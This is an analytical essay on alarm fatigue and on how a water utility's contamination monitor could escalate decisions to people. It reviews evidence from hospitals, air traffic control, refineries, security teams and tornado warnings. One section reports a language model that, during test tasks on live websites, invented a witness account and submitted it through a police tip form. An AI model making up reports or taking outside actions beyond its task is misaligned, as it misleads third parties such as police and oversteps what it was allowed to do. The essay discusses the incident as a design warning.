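Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. About 90 per cent of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering more alarms when more were true. Most of the others answered either all of the alarms or none.

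Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are real is a poor strategy. If an alarm with a 25 per cent chance of being real is worth answering, so is every other alarm with the same chance, unless responders can tell them apart. Someone who answers a quarter of them at random will miss three quarters of the real events.

False alarms can also slow people down when they do respond. In Dixon, Wickens and McCarley's *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), 32 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching for failures on a gauge that took some arithmetic to read. Failures occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm, and a second had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

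Students whose alarm tended to sound falsely took an average of 1.91 seconds to report a failure, compared with 0.88 seconds for those whose alarm tended to miss failures and 0.82 seconds for those with no alarm. The first group still agreed with 93 per cent of the true alarms, so they were probably slower because they checked the gauge before answering.

That much could be a reasonable response to an unreliable alarm, but the students' behaviour when the alarm was silent is harder to explain that way. The first group's alarm never missed a failure, so those students could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Yet they tracked the target worse during silent trials than students with a perfect alarm did, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge anyway. One explanation from Dixon and colleagues is that obvious false alarms made the students think of the whole system as error-prone.

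Some researchers have concluded from laboratory experiments with students that false alarms harm performance more than misses. This ranking probably doesn't apply to contamination, because the students could see a failure on the gauge when the alarm missed it, whereas an operator can't see a poison in a pipe. Even in the laboratory, the ranking depends on the task. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, tested alerts on a cockpit traffic display. They found that a setting with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a concurrent task, while alerts prone to misses harmed performance.

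### Nurses and bedside monitors

Hospitals have the most detailed records of alarms. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every alarm from 461 intensive-care patients in San Francisco over 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, most of them silent messages on a screen. Audible alarms sounded 187 times per bed per day, or about once every eight minutes. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that had signalled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89 per cent of them false, although a single patient with weak electrical signals had produced 45 per cent of the alarms they checked.

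Many true alarms also wasted people's attention. Excluding one patient whose implanted device was already stopping each attack, 168 alarms correctly detected ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heartbeat. Only 12 of these episodes lasted the 30 seconds at which treatment guidelines apply.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded. Bonafide, Localio and Holmes (2017), in *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*, filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 patients in a children's hospital. Of 11,745 alarms, only 50 needed action, and Becker's Hospital Review gives the median response time as 10.4 minutes. But the nurses reached a child in a little over a minute when the alarm indicated a potentially lethal heart rhythm, and they responded about twice as fast when the same child's earlier alarms had needed treatment.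 Both patterns look like good judgement about which alarms matter. Responses also slowed by about 15 per cent with each hour of the shift, which looks more like tiredness or a growing workload.

Swedish emergency departments show a similar pattern. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three hospitals. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms in a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones in 132 seconds. The study estimates that another 100 alarms an hour would delay confirmation of the most severe alarms by less than a second and of the others by about 21 seconds. Staff seem to have kept confirming urgent alarms quickly by letting the others wait. But confirming an alarm only means pressing a button at the monitor, and some staff believed the constant beeping did delay their response to patients.

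#### Does cutting alarms improve the response?

Hospitals can reduce alarms. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a 2026 review, describes an American project that adjusted the alarm limits for heart and breathing rates by 15 per cent and cut alarms that needed no action by 43 per cent. The project reported no loss of safety, but one so small would be unlikely to detect a rare missed emergency.

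There is less evidence that people respond better after false alarms are reduced. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses were trained to manage alarms, and the share of alarms that were false fell from 79.5 to 48.9 per cent. Effective responses rose only from 38.9 to 46.9 per cent. The study had no control group, so the training may not account for all of that increase. In *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) found that changing the monitors' settings and training the nurses was not enough.

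A randomised trial in a children's hospital shows that an effective remedy can fail if staff rarely use it. Staff on four units met regularly to discuss the patients with the most alarms. The patients they discussed had 97 fewer alarms a day than those they did not, but each unit discussed fewer than one patient a day, so the total number of alarms hardly changed. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, found little direct evidence on whether staff on quieter units watch their patients better, or whether the improvements last.

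### Air traffic controllers who did not stop responding

The best evidence that false alarms do not inevitably cause a "cry wolf" effect comes from air traffic control. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined 495 warnings that two aircraft might come too close. Of these, 45 per cent were false, with rates ranging from 28 to 58 per cent across control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more alerts, but there was no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded to them more slowly. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), an earlier version of the analysis, also reports that aircraft did not lose safe separation more often at those centres.

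Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded because they could already see the problem on radar. The alert was a backup to this independent evidence. At least 42 per cent of the alerts at every centre were true, a proportion that a contamination monitor is unlikely to approach.

Other measurements of controllers are harder to interpret. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 per cent of conflict alerts for aircraft between airports were nuisances. They based this partly on whether controllers had responded, so the estimate can't show that nuisance alerts cause controllers to stop responding. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers didn't respond to most alerts, but many of the alerts were very brief, so the lack of response doesn't necessarily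 mean that controllers had grown careless.

False alarms may make controllers' work harder even if they keep responding. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024), experts judged 313 of 315 alerts false. Of 26 controllers in the accompanying survey, 73 per cent reported a higher workload and 38 per cent a poorer grasp of the traffic around them. These are opinions from a small group, but they suggest that a false-alarm rate of 99 per cent is harder to work with than one of 45 per cent.

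### Floods of alarms in a control room

On 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and staff shut down every unit but one. *Explosion et incendies Raffinerie Texaco*, a note by Belgium's chemical-risk directorate, explains that a low-level alarm then led to several valves closing, and that one failed to reopen although the control room's screens showed it as open. Liquid overfilled the vessels for hours until a corroded pipe gave way and released about 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour, which exploded. According to Process Engineering's *Luck helped mitigate Texaco fire*, 26 people were injured and rebuilding cost about £48 million.

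In the last 11 minutes before the explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery, the two operators received 275 alarms, about one every two and a half seconds. Many came from real disturbances, so a lower false-alarm rate would not have solved the problem. The operators needed to know that liquid was entering a vessel faster than it was leaving. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator (HSE), lists the excessive alarms as one of several causes, along with poor maintenance, screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

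IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, concluded that a plant should limit its alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor. EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of industrial equipment users, and ISA-18.2, an American standard, now give figures for that number.

| | EEMUA 191 | ISA-18.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, per operator | Fewer than one alarm in 10 minutes is very likely acceptable, and more than one a minute is very likely unacceptable | About 150 a day is likely acceptable, and about 300 is the most an operator can manage |
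| During an upset, per operator | Fewer than 10 in the first 10 minutes should be manageable, and more than 100 is excessive | A flood begins at more than 10 in 10 minutes, and should occupy less than 1 per cent of the time |

By either measure, Milford Haven's operators had no chance of considering each alarm. They received about 250 in ten minutes.

The limits concern workload and do not guarantee that any of the alarms are real. They suit alarms that an operator can deal with quickly from the control room, but a contamination alert can take much longer. In *Optimizing alert occurrence in the Cincinnati contamination warning system* (Allgeier, Haas and Pickard, 2011), investigating about one alert a day took roughly seven staff hours a month, or about 14 minutes per alert. At 144 alerts a day, or one every ten minutes, investigations of that length would take about 34 staff hours a day.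 A utility should set its alert budget (the number of false alarms a day that its reviewers can handle) based on how long an investigation takes.

### Security teams with more alerts than analysts

Teams that watch computer networks for intruders often get far more alerts than they can investigate. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) notes that most intrusion alerts tend to be false, and that overwhelmed analysts are more likely to overlook real incidents.

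Prophet Security surveyed 282 security leaders in 2025. On average, their organisations received 960 alerts a day and never investigated 40 per cent of them, and 61 per cent of the leaders said their teams had ignored an alert that later proved critical. These figures may be too high, because Prophet sells AI tools for investigating alerts and relied on managers' answers rather than logs. If each alert took 15 minutes to investigate, 960 alerts would require 240 hours of work a day, or 30 analysts working eight hours each. A team of ten would have to leave most of them uninvestigated even if its analysts were attentive and trusted the alerts, so what is called "fatigue" would largely be a shortage of time.

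### Tornado warnings and boil-water notices

About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so researchers have had many chances to study whether false alarms make the public less likely to respond. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, after accounting for differences such as tornado strength, more people died where the recent false-alarm rate was higher. An increase of one standard deviation in that rate raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor et al., 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action.

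Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) found no such effect in four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter, and people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

These results are difficult to reconcile. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths, which people can't misreport, but places with many false alarms may differ in unmeasured ways. Surveys ask about behaviour directly but rely on honest answers. Trainor and colleagues also found that residents' impressions of the false-alarm rate did not track the actual rate, so it is unclear how the actual rate could have changed their behaviour. Given the casualty figures, a moderate effect seems more likely than none, but I would not put much weight on the estimated size.

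Studies of boil-water notices mostly measure whether people comply, without testing the effect of earlier false alarms. *A community waterborne outbreak of salmonellosis and the effectiveness of a boil water order* (Angulo et al., 1997) reports that during a 1993 *Salmonella* outbreak in Gideon, Missouri, nearly a third of those surveyed drank unboiled tap water after learning of the order, more often because they forgot than because they didn't believe it. *Compliance with boil water advice following a water contamination incident in the Netherlands* (Karagiannis et al., 2009) reports that after *E. coli* appeared in Dutch tap water in 2007, 82 per cent of respondents in the affected area said they had followed the advice.

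Even a trusted notice leaves some people exposed. Repeating it might do more good than worrying about the district's last false alarm, because a second message reminds people who forgot the first.

### Which findings apply to a water utility

Probability matching probably matters less in a utility than in a laboratory. The students in Bliss's experiment had to neglect another task to answer an alarm, whereas investigating alerts is part of a utility employee's job. Allgeier and colleagues report that Cincinnati staff investigated nearly all their alerts during the last six months of the evaluation, and that the utility found one alert a day acceptable. This is the most relevant evidence on what staff will tolerate, though the staff were in a closely watched pilot.

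Someone who has investigated 500 alerts and found a harmless cause each time may still investigate the next one, but settle too quickly on a harmless explanation. Earlier harmless episodes of cloudy water seem to have had this effect in Milwaukee. Counting completed investigations would not detect this problem, but utilities could look for it by adding simulated contamination to the data and recording whether the investigator recognises it.

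The reassuring results from air traffic control apply best to faults that operators can check for themselves, such as a burst main that lowers pressure at several gauges. They apply less well to contamination, because operators usually have no other way to check the water until someone takes a sample. Alarm floods are a danger for any utility with a control room. A power cut or an intrusion can disturb pumps, tanks and communications at once, setting off so many alarms that operators miss the one that explains the others.

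Tornado studies are a weaker guide to how people respond to water notices. A resident of a tornado-prone county may hear several warnings a year and need to shelter for only minutes each time. Most water customers seldom receive a notice, but when they do, they may have to boil water for days. Because false notices are rare, they might cause little distrust, but each one is also more memorable.

### Adding the cost of attention to the threshold

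A needless action can do harm after it ends if it weakens the response to later alarms. Let A be this attention cost, in the same units as F (the harm of acting when nothing is wrong) and H. Acting on a false alarm then costs F + A, so acting does more good than harm when:

p > (F + A) ÷ (F + A + H)

In the district of 20,000 people, F was 1 and H was 49. If A is 0.5, the threshold for isolation rises from 2 per cent to about 3 per cent (1.5 ÷ 50.5).

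An attention cost of 0.5 is quite large. Suppose that real contamination occurs once in 20 years and that people remember a needless isolation for one year, so the chance of a real event in that year is about 5 per cent. For A to reach 0.5, the needless isolation would have to reduce the benefit of acting in that event by about a fifth (0.05 × 0.2 × 49 ≈ 0.5). Even if it destroyed the whole benefit, A would be only 2.45 and the threshold would be 6.6 per cent. On these assumptions, the concern that a false alarm will weaken later responses is never enough to justify doing nothing when the probability of contamination is 10 per cent.

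The loss of trust from a false alarm, A, makes more difference to mild actions. With an F of 0.1 and an H of 30, the do-not-drink notice had a threshold of 0.3 per cent. If a needless notice also has an A of 0.5, the threshold rises to 2 per cent, six times as high. A text message costs almost nothing to send, so lost trust could easily be the main harm of a needless notice. But if a needless notice and a needless isolation damage trust equally, A does not affect the choice between them, and isolation is still better above 4.5 per cent.

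For alerts that only staff see, much of A may come from time taken away from ordinary faults. The same people deal with burst mains and failed pumps, which are far more common than poisonings. A also changes with how often false alarms occur. One a month might keep investigators in practice without distracting them from other work, while the tenth in an hour could make them miss something important. A monitor that uses a fixed A would alert too rarely in the first case and too often in the second.

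### Ways to reduce alarms, and what each can miss

The safest way to reduce false alarms is to stop them at their source, for example by repairing a sensor or cancelling an alarm that requires no action. Other methods hide, delay or reorder alarms, and each can cause people to miss an event that the system detected.

**Grouping** combines alarms that probably share a cause. In Cincinnati, a chlorine surge that reached six stations could have produced one message with a map instead of six alerts. But grouping can hide a second event. If a pump fault has already produced 20 alarms, the software might add a chlorine change caused by a contaminant to the same group. It should start a new group when a reading, such as a change upstream of the pump, doesn't fit the first explanation.

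Ranking puts the most important alarms first without removing any, but an alarm that nobody has time to check is effectively removed. Ranking by probability alone would put a likely sensor fault above an unlikely poisoning, so the ranking should also reflect how much harm a quick response could prevent. Staff can check a few low-ranked alarms at random each week to find common ranking mistakes, but these checks would almost certainly miss an event that happens once in 20 years.

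Suppression silences an alarm under set conditions, such as just after a pump starts. A real event can happen under those conditions, and an intruder can fake them. An intruder can also trigger the same harmless alarm repeatedly until tired operators silence it themselves. ISA-18.2 lets operators "shelve" an alarm temporarily, and a time limit keeps a silence meant for one shift from lasting months. A utility could also exempt alarms that point to a fast-acting poison from being silenced.

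**AI filtering** can use more context than a fixed rule. For example, a language model might check the maintenance log before dismissing an alert and find that a crew was flushing the pipe. In Eilertsen and colleagues' system for security alerts, the model searches the logs and can classify an alert as malicious, benign or uncertain, or request another search. The "uncertain" option matters because a filter without it has to guess when the evidence is unclear, and will sometimes discard a real event.

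A filter's value depends on how many alarms people neglect without it. Suppose a filter passes 95 per cent of real alarms. A security team that investigates a random 60 per cent of its alarms would catch 60 per cent of the real ones. If the filter removed enough false alarms for the team to investigate all the rest, the team would catch 95 per cent. In Cincinnati, where staff already investigated nearly every alarm, the same filter would save a few hours a month but discard one real alarm in 20. A utility that has enough staff to investigate every alarm would be better off without the filter.

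Britain's water industry is trying several of these methods together. Ofwat, the economic regulator for water in England and Wales, is funding Smart Alarm Management, a project that launched in July 2026. According to Water Online's *Ofwat-Funded Smart Alarm Project Hits Key Milestones*, the project will use AI to sort and prioritise control-room alarms and help controllers find their root causes. A separate group is writing guidelines for water companies based on alarm standards from the oil and gas industry. By November, the technical team had designed the tool and planned its AI features, but the tool's effect on controllers is still unknown.

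A large fall in the number of alarms would not be enough to show that the tool works, because it could have removed either noise or real warnings. The project could test this by replaying the alarms from past floods, pollution incidents and supply failures. It could record how often the tool hid or delayed the alarm that mattered, and whether controllers found the cause sooner than they did with the full list.

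## Passing the decision to a person

Escalation means passing a signal, and the decision about it, to a person with the authority to act. After raising an alarm, the monitor may have to wait for that person's answer. How well escalation works depends on how much the monitor does by itself, what it sends to the person, and what happens if the person doesn't reply.

### Five ways to divide the decision

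The table shows five designs for the district of 20,000 people where chlorine falls at three in the morning.

| Design | What the monitor does | Speed | Work for staff | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise only | Raises an alarm | Slowest | Investigate every alarm and choose a response | Nobody acts |
| Propose and wait | Prepares to close the valve and asks for approval | Depends on how soon someone answers | Check each proposal | Nobody answers, or someone approves without checking |
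| Act unless vetoed | Announces that it will close the valve in 20 minutes | Known in advance | Watch for announcements and cancel mistakes | Nobody sees the announcement in time |
| Act reversibly and report | Isolates a spare tank and informs the operator | Immediate | Check afterwards and undo the action | A temporary measure stays in place too long |
| Act automatically | Closes the valve when readings cross a limit | Immediate | Almost none until something goes wrong | The same mistake recurs whenever the same conditions do |

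"Propose and wait" and "act unless vetoed" may look almost identical on a screen, but they have opposite results when the operator doesn't respond. If the operator is asleep, the valve stays open under "propose and wait" and closes under "act unless vetoed". Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, treat this as the crucial distinction in human oversight of infrastructure. They would require approval for high-consequence decisions, such as restoring or reconfiguring a service, and allow full automation for tasks such as balancing electrical load within milliseconds. They based their scheme on standards and earlier literature and did not test it on operators. They also expect one system to use several designs at once, which suits water systems well. A monitor could isolate a spare tank by itself but request approval before closing the only main.

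*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a network security system that can't reach a verdict until it has evidence from at least two sources, and can't make the changes it proposes until an analyst clicks to approve them. The researchers report a median of 6.3 seconds from detection to approval. However they measured it, a cycle that short gives an analyst little time to read the evidence and disagree.

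*BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) splits the work by how clear the threat is. Fixed rules respond at once to known attacks, while a language model works in the background on ambiguous evidence and on attacks that the rules have failed to stop. On test networks with industrial equipment, one attack left traces too noisy for the rules, which failed to protect any of the five assets. With the language model added, the system protected all five. Some of its actions, such as isolating a computer, are temporary, and someone must decide when to lift them, as with a closed water valve. Lifting them too soon lets the intruder back in, while leaving them in place too long keeps people from their work.

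### Relays and rupture valves

A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a power line and opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault. On a high-voltage line, this usually takes about a tenth of a second, too fast for an operator to approve each trip. Engineers call a relay dependable if it trips when there is a fault, and secure if it doesn't trip otherwise.

It is easy to reduce a relay's missed faults by accepting more needless trips, or the reverse. Suppose that each relay fails to trip in 1 per cent of faults, trips needlessly in 1 per cent of harmless disturbances, and makes its mistakes independently of other relays.

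| Arrangement | Fails to trip | Trips needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| One relay | 1% | 1% |
| Two relays, either can trip the line | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two relays, both must agree | 2% | 0.01% |
| Three relays, any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Engineers have traditionally favoured dependability because a fault that stays on the line can destroy equipment or injure someone, while a transmission grid can normally lose one line without cutting anyone off. F (the harm of acting when nothing is wrong) is therefore small, so the threshold for tripping is low.

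On a strained grid, F is much larger. On 14 August 2003, a relay in Ohio tripped the Sammis–Star line because heavy current and low voltage registered as a fault, although there was none. The cascade that followed cut off power to about 50 million people, including those in New York City. A second relay of the same type would probably have tripped too, because it would have measured the same current. The relay had no information about the rest of the grid, where losing one more line had become dangerous.

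Pipelines leave more time. When a gas pipeline burst in San Bruno, California, in September 2010, PG&E took 95 minutes to stop the gas, partly because workers had to drive to the valves and close them by hand. Eight people died. Since 2022, American rules have required most new large pipelines to have rupture valves that close automatically or by remote control. Operators must close them within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture, so operators who are slow to identify it can meet the limit and still close the valves too late.

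An automatic gas valve avoids the delay of waiting for an operator, but it may close by mistake, because a sudden rise in demand on a cold morning can lower the pressure much as a rupture does. Technicians may then have to relight appliances building by building, as they did in Newport. With a remote-controlled valve, an operator can first check whether a compressor has failed or a large customer has started drawing gas.

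Relays and rupture valves measure something close to the danger, and the harm they prevent grows within seconds or minutes. A fall in chlorine is much weaker evidence of poison, and the harm often takes hours. Relays and valves are therefore a poor precedent for closing a district's only main. They are a better precedent for stopping a well pump when its chlorinator fails, provided that other wells can supply the town.

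### What the person needs to know

An operator who receives only the alarm "abnormal water quality, 93%" has to start the investigation from scratch. A useful escalation has six parts, illustrated here for the night-time district.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Free chlorine fell from 0.9 to 0.6 milligrams per litre between 3:00 and 3:20. A second sensor, on a separate data link, shows the same fall. One customer has reported a chemical smell. |
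| Probability | About 3 per cent that the water is contaminated, though it could be anywhere from 0.5 to 10. |
| Benign explanations | No pump has started, no crew is flushing pipes, and the sensors passed their self-tests. Nobody has checked the chlorine dose at the treatment plant. |
| Time left | Few people will drink the water before 6:00. A technician needs 40 minutes to reach the site. |
| Options | Send a technician, issue a do-not-drink notice, or close the main, which would cut off 20,000 people and a hospital. |
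| Default action | If nobody answers by 3:35, the monitor will call the duty manager and send a technician. It will not close the main. |

The unchecked explanation may be the most useful item, because the operator can look up the chlorine dose in a couple of minutes and perhaps settle the matter, as plant data did for Cincinnati's chlorine surge. If the monitor listed only the explanations it had ruled out, contamination would seem more likely than it is.

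The monitor should give the operator the range, 0.5 to 10 per cent, as well as the 3 per cent estimate. Closing the main would do more harm than good at 0.5 per cent but could be the right choice at 10 per cent, so the operator can see that a test is worth more than an immediate decision. The deadline should depend on when people will be exposed, because one based only on how long the monitor has waited could rush the operator for no reason.

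The order in which the message presents information might also help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), found that people accepted fewer wrong answers from an AI when the design made them think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. Participants liked these designs less than ordinary explanations. An operator could see the readings first and give a rough judgement before the probability appears, which would take a minute or so.

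The monitor also needs a rule for which cases to pass to a person. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes a system with one policy trained to pursue threats and another trained to be cautious. Disagreement between the two, or weak evidence, is a signal to involve a person. On a dataset of attacks on internet-connected devices, the system flagged 1.8 per cent of harmless cases, compared with 8.4 to 11.2 per cent for three other systems. At one decision every two minutes, a 1.8 per cent rate would still produce about 13 false alarms a day. The two policies also learn from the same data, so they could agree on a wrong answer. The next section covers how a model can learn when to leave a case to a person.

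### Escalation to the wrong place

On 18 July 2026, a language model sent the police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the case in October, along with other unintended actions by its Claude models on real websites. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the site gave no description of the killer.

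Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and that the Philadelphia police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic considered the real-world impact of all these cases minimal, but it turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

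The model was carrying out a test task and had no suspicion to report, so this was not a failed escalation. It is still a warning for utilities, because a monitor that can fill in forms or send email could report an imaginary poisoning to the police, a hospital or a newspaper. Those recipients might not have a spam filter to catch the false report, and they might act on it.

Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. A list of prohibited actions covers only the actions its author thought of, so a utility would do better to list the few people the monitor may contact and block everything else. Each message should also be clearly labeled as written by software about an unconfirmed event.

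However, the list should include more than one person. In Walkerton, the laboratory sent its *E. coli* results to the general manager, who concealed them. Ontario later required laboratories to report unsafe results directly to health officials as well. A utility and its health department could agree in advance on a few kinds of alert that go to both, so that no single person can suppress them and the department knows what they mean.

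### When nobody answers

Every escalation has a default action, even if nobody chose it. Under "propose and wait", the default is to do nothing. That may be reasonable, but the utility should choose it deliberately.

Suppose the probability of contamination is 6 per cent and the on-call operator can investigate in half an hour, as accurately as the field test described earlier. If the benefit of isolation falls steadily to zero over ten hours, waiting half an hour reduces it by 5 per cent. The operator answers 80 per cent of the time, and it is too late at night for a notice to reach many people.

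| Plan | Average harm prevented |
|---|---|
| Isolate at once without asking | 2.00 |
| Ask, and do nothing if nobody answers | 1.97 |
| Ask, and isolate after half an hour if nobody answers | 2.34 |

Asking a person is clearly worthwhile here only if the monitor can act when nobody answers. But at a probability of 1 per cent, isolating after an unanswered call would do about 0.5 units more harm than good. The right default therefore depends on the alarm and on whether the utility can trust the monitor's probability. The two estimates for a cluster of alerts in Cincinnati were 6 and 0.6 per cent. If 0.6 per cent is right, the plan that looks best in the table would do more harm than good whenever nobody answers. Until a utility has tested its monitor's probabilities, it should use milder defaults, such as calling a second person, sending a technician or isolating a spare tank.

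An unanswered call is usually not evidence of a problem with the water, since people sleep through phone calls. But if the operator, the duty manager and the control room all fail to answer, an intruder may have disabled the phones. An intruder who can block calls can also trigger whatever the monitor does by default when no one answers, which could mean cutting off the district's water or letting a real attack continue. The monitor should have a second route to staff that doesn't depend on the utility's own network, and a failure of both routes should count as evidence of compromise.

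American drinking-water law sets a default for missed consultations. After some test results, such as excessive turbidity, a utility must consult its regulator within 24 hours. If the consultation doesn't happen, the utility must issue the most urgent kind of public notice within the next 24 hours. Such a warning is milder than a shut-off and much safer than doing nothing.

#### Authority and reversal

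A senior manager should authorise the default in writing before it is needed, after talking to the health department, the fire service and the hospital. The authorisation should state the evidence required, the largest area the monitor may isolate and the date the permission expires. If the monitor then closes a valve because an operator slept through a phone call, the manager, not the operator, has decided how such cases are handled and can be asked to defend that decision.

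People can also override a good default. In July 2010, an Enbridge oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, setting off alarms in the control room. The company's procedures required controllers to stop the line if they could not resolve the alarms within ten minutes. The controllers blamed a pocket of vapour in the pipe, exceeded the limit and restarted the pumps twice. Oil escaped for more than 17 hours, until an employee of a gas utility reported it. A rule protects against very little if anyone with a plausible explanation can set it aside. A utility could require a second person, outside the control room, to agree before anyone overrides the default.

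Undoing an action needs as much planning as taking it. If the monitor closes a valve, a timer that reopens it after two hours could release contaminated water, but keeping it closed until someone wakes up could leave a hospital without water. The authorisation should specify who may reopen the valve, what test they need first, whom the monitor calls if the first two people don't answer, and when the lack of water becomes the greater danger.

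Cancelling can also fail if it doesn't stop every queued task, as Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* points out. If an operator cancels an isolation after the monitor has queued a text message to 20,000 people and a command to stop the pumps, the district could still get a false warning and lose its water.

### Must a person always decide?

Relays in the power grid already cut off electricity without waiting for a person to decide, and few people object, though many would say that only a person should decide to cut off a town's water. For slower and less certain decisions, there is experimental evidence both for and against leaving the decision to a person.

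#### Accountability and local knowledge

A person can explain a decision to the public, answer to a court and lose a job over it. Knowing this may also make that person more careful. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), students who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors with an automated aid than students who did not expect to explain themselves. But in an earlier experiment with professional pilots, *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), telling the pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

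It is also fair to hold a person accountable only if they could have decided otherwise. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame when a largely automatic system fails. An operator who has 30 seconds to approve a closure and no way to check the evidence fits that description.

People may also know things that the monitor doesn't. An operator might remember that a contractor is working on the main, or that the sensor always gives bad readings after heavy rain. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-protection hotline where a technical fault had made some risk scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They also had the caller's account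 and the family's records, whereas an operator who sees only the monitor's summary has no such records to check it against.

#### Automation bias and rubber-stamping

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of checking for oneself. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulator, some with an automated aid and some without. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of those events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, about 65 per cent of responses followed it, even though the gauges were correct and contradicted it.

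In the 1998 simulator experiment, pilots received a false message that an engine was on fire and shut the engine down, although no other instrument showed a fire. Many later remembered supporting signs that had not been there. After a shut-off, an operator's report that "the other readings looked wrong too" may therefore be unreliable, and reviewers should check it against the saved data.

Expertise only partly protects people from following an AI's wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced group classified 82 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

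A person whose approval is required can approve a flawed action even when trying to check it. In *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems* (2001), Olson and Sarter asked 30 airline pilots to respond to air traffic control instructions that contained a hidden conflict, such as incompatible goals or an autopilot that would do more than the pilot expected. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially under time pressure. A utility operator would face a similar task if asked to approve closing a valve when that would send contaminated water down another pipe. The proposal should therefore name the valve and show what would happen in the network after it closed.

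Adding a person doesn't reliably improve decisions. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. For contamination, nobody has shown that a monitor is better than an experienced operator with access to the pump logs, so these results favour keeping the operator for now.

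#### Delay and unstaffed nights

Small utilities may have nobody on duty at night, so a monitor has to wake someone. In *Effects of Sleep Inertia on Cognition* (2006), Wertz, Ronda and colleagues gave nine volunteers simple additions to do as soon as they woke. The volunteers did worse then than they later did after a whole night without sleep. The most severe impairment passed within about ten minutes, but some lasted up to two hours. The study was tiny, but it is a good reason to give a newly woken operator ten minutes before asking for a decision, if the suspected contaminant makes that delay safe. Several small utilities could also share a staffed night desk, though its staff would know less about each local system.

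An intruder may move to a second machine in less than ten minutes. Boboila and colleagues cite an average of 29 minutes between first access and that move, with a fastest recorded time of 27 seconds. At that speed, automatically isolating one computer is easier to defend than automatically isolating a district, because F is much smaller for one computer.

### A simulated comparison of people and a language model

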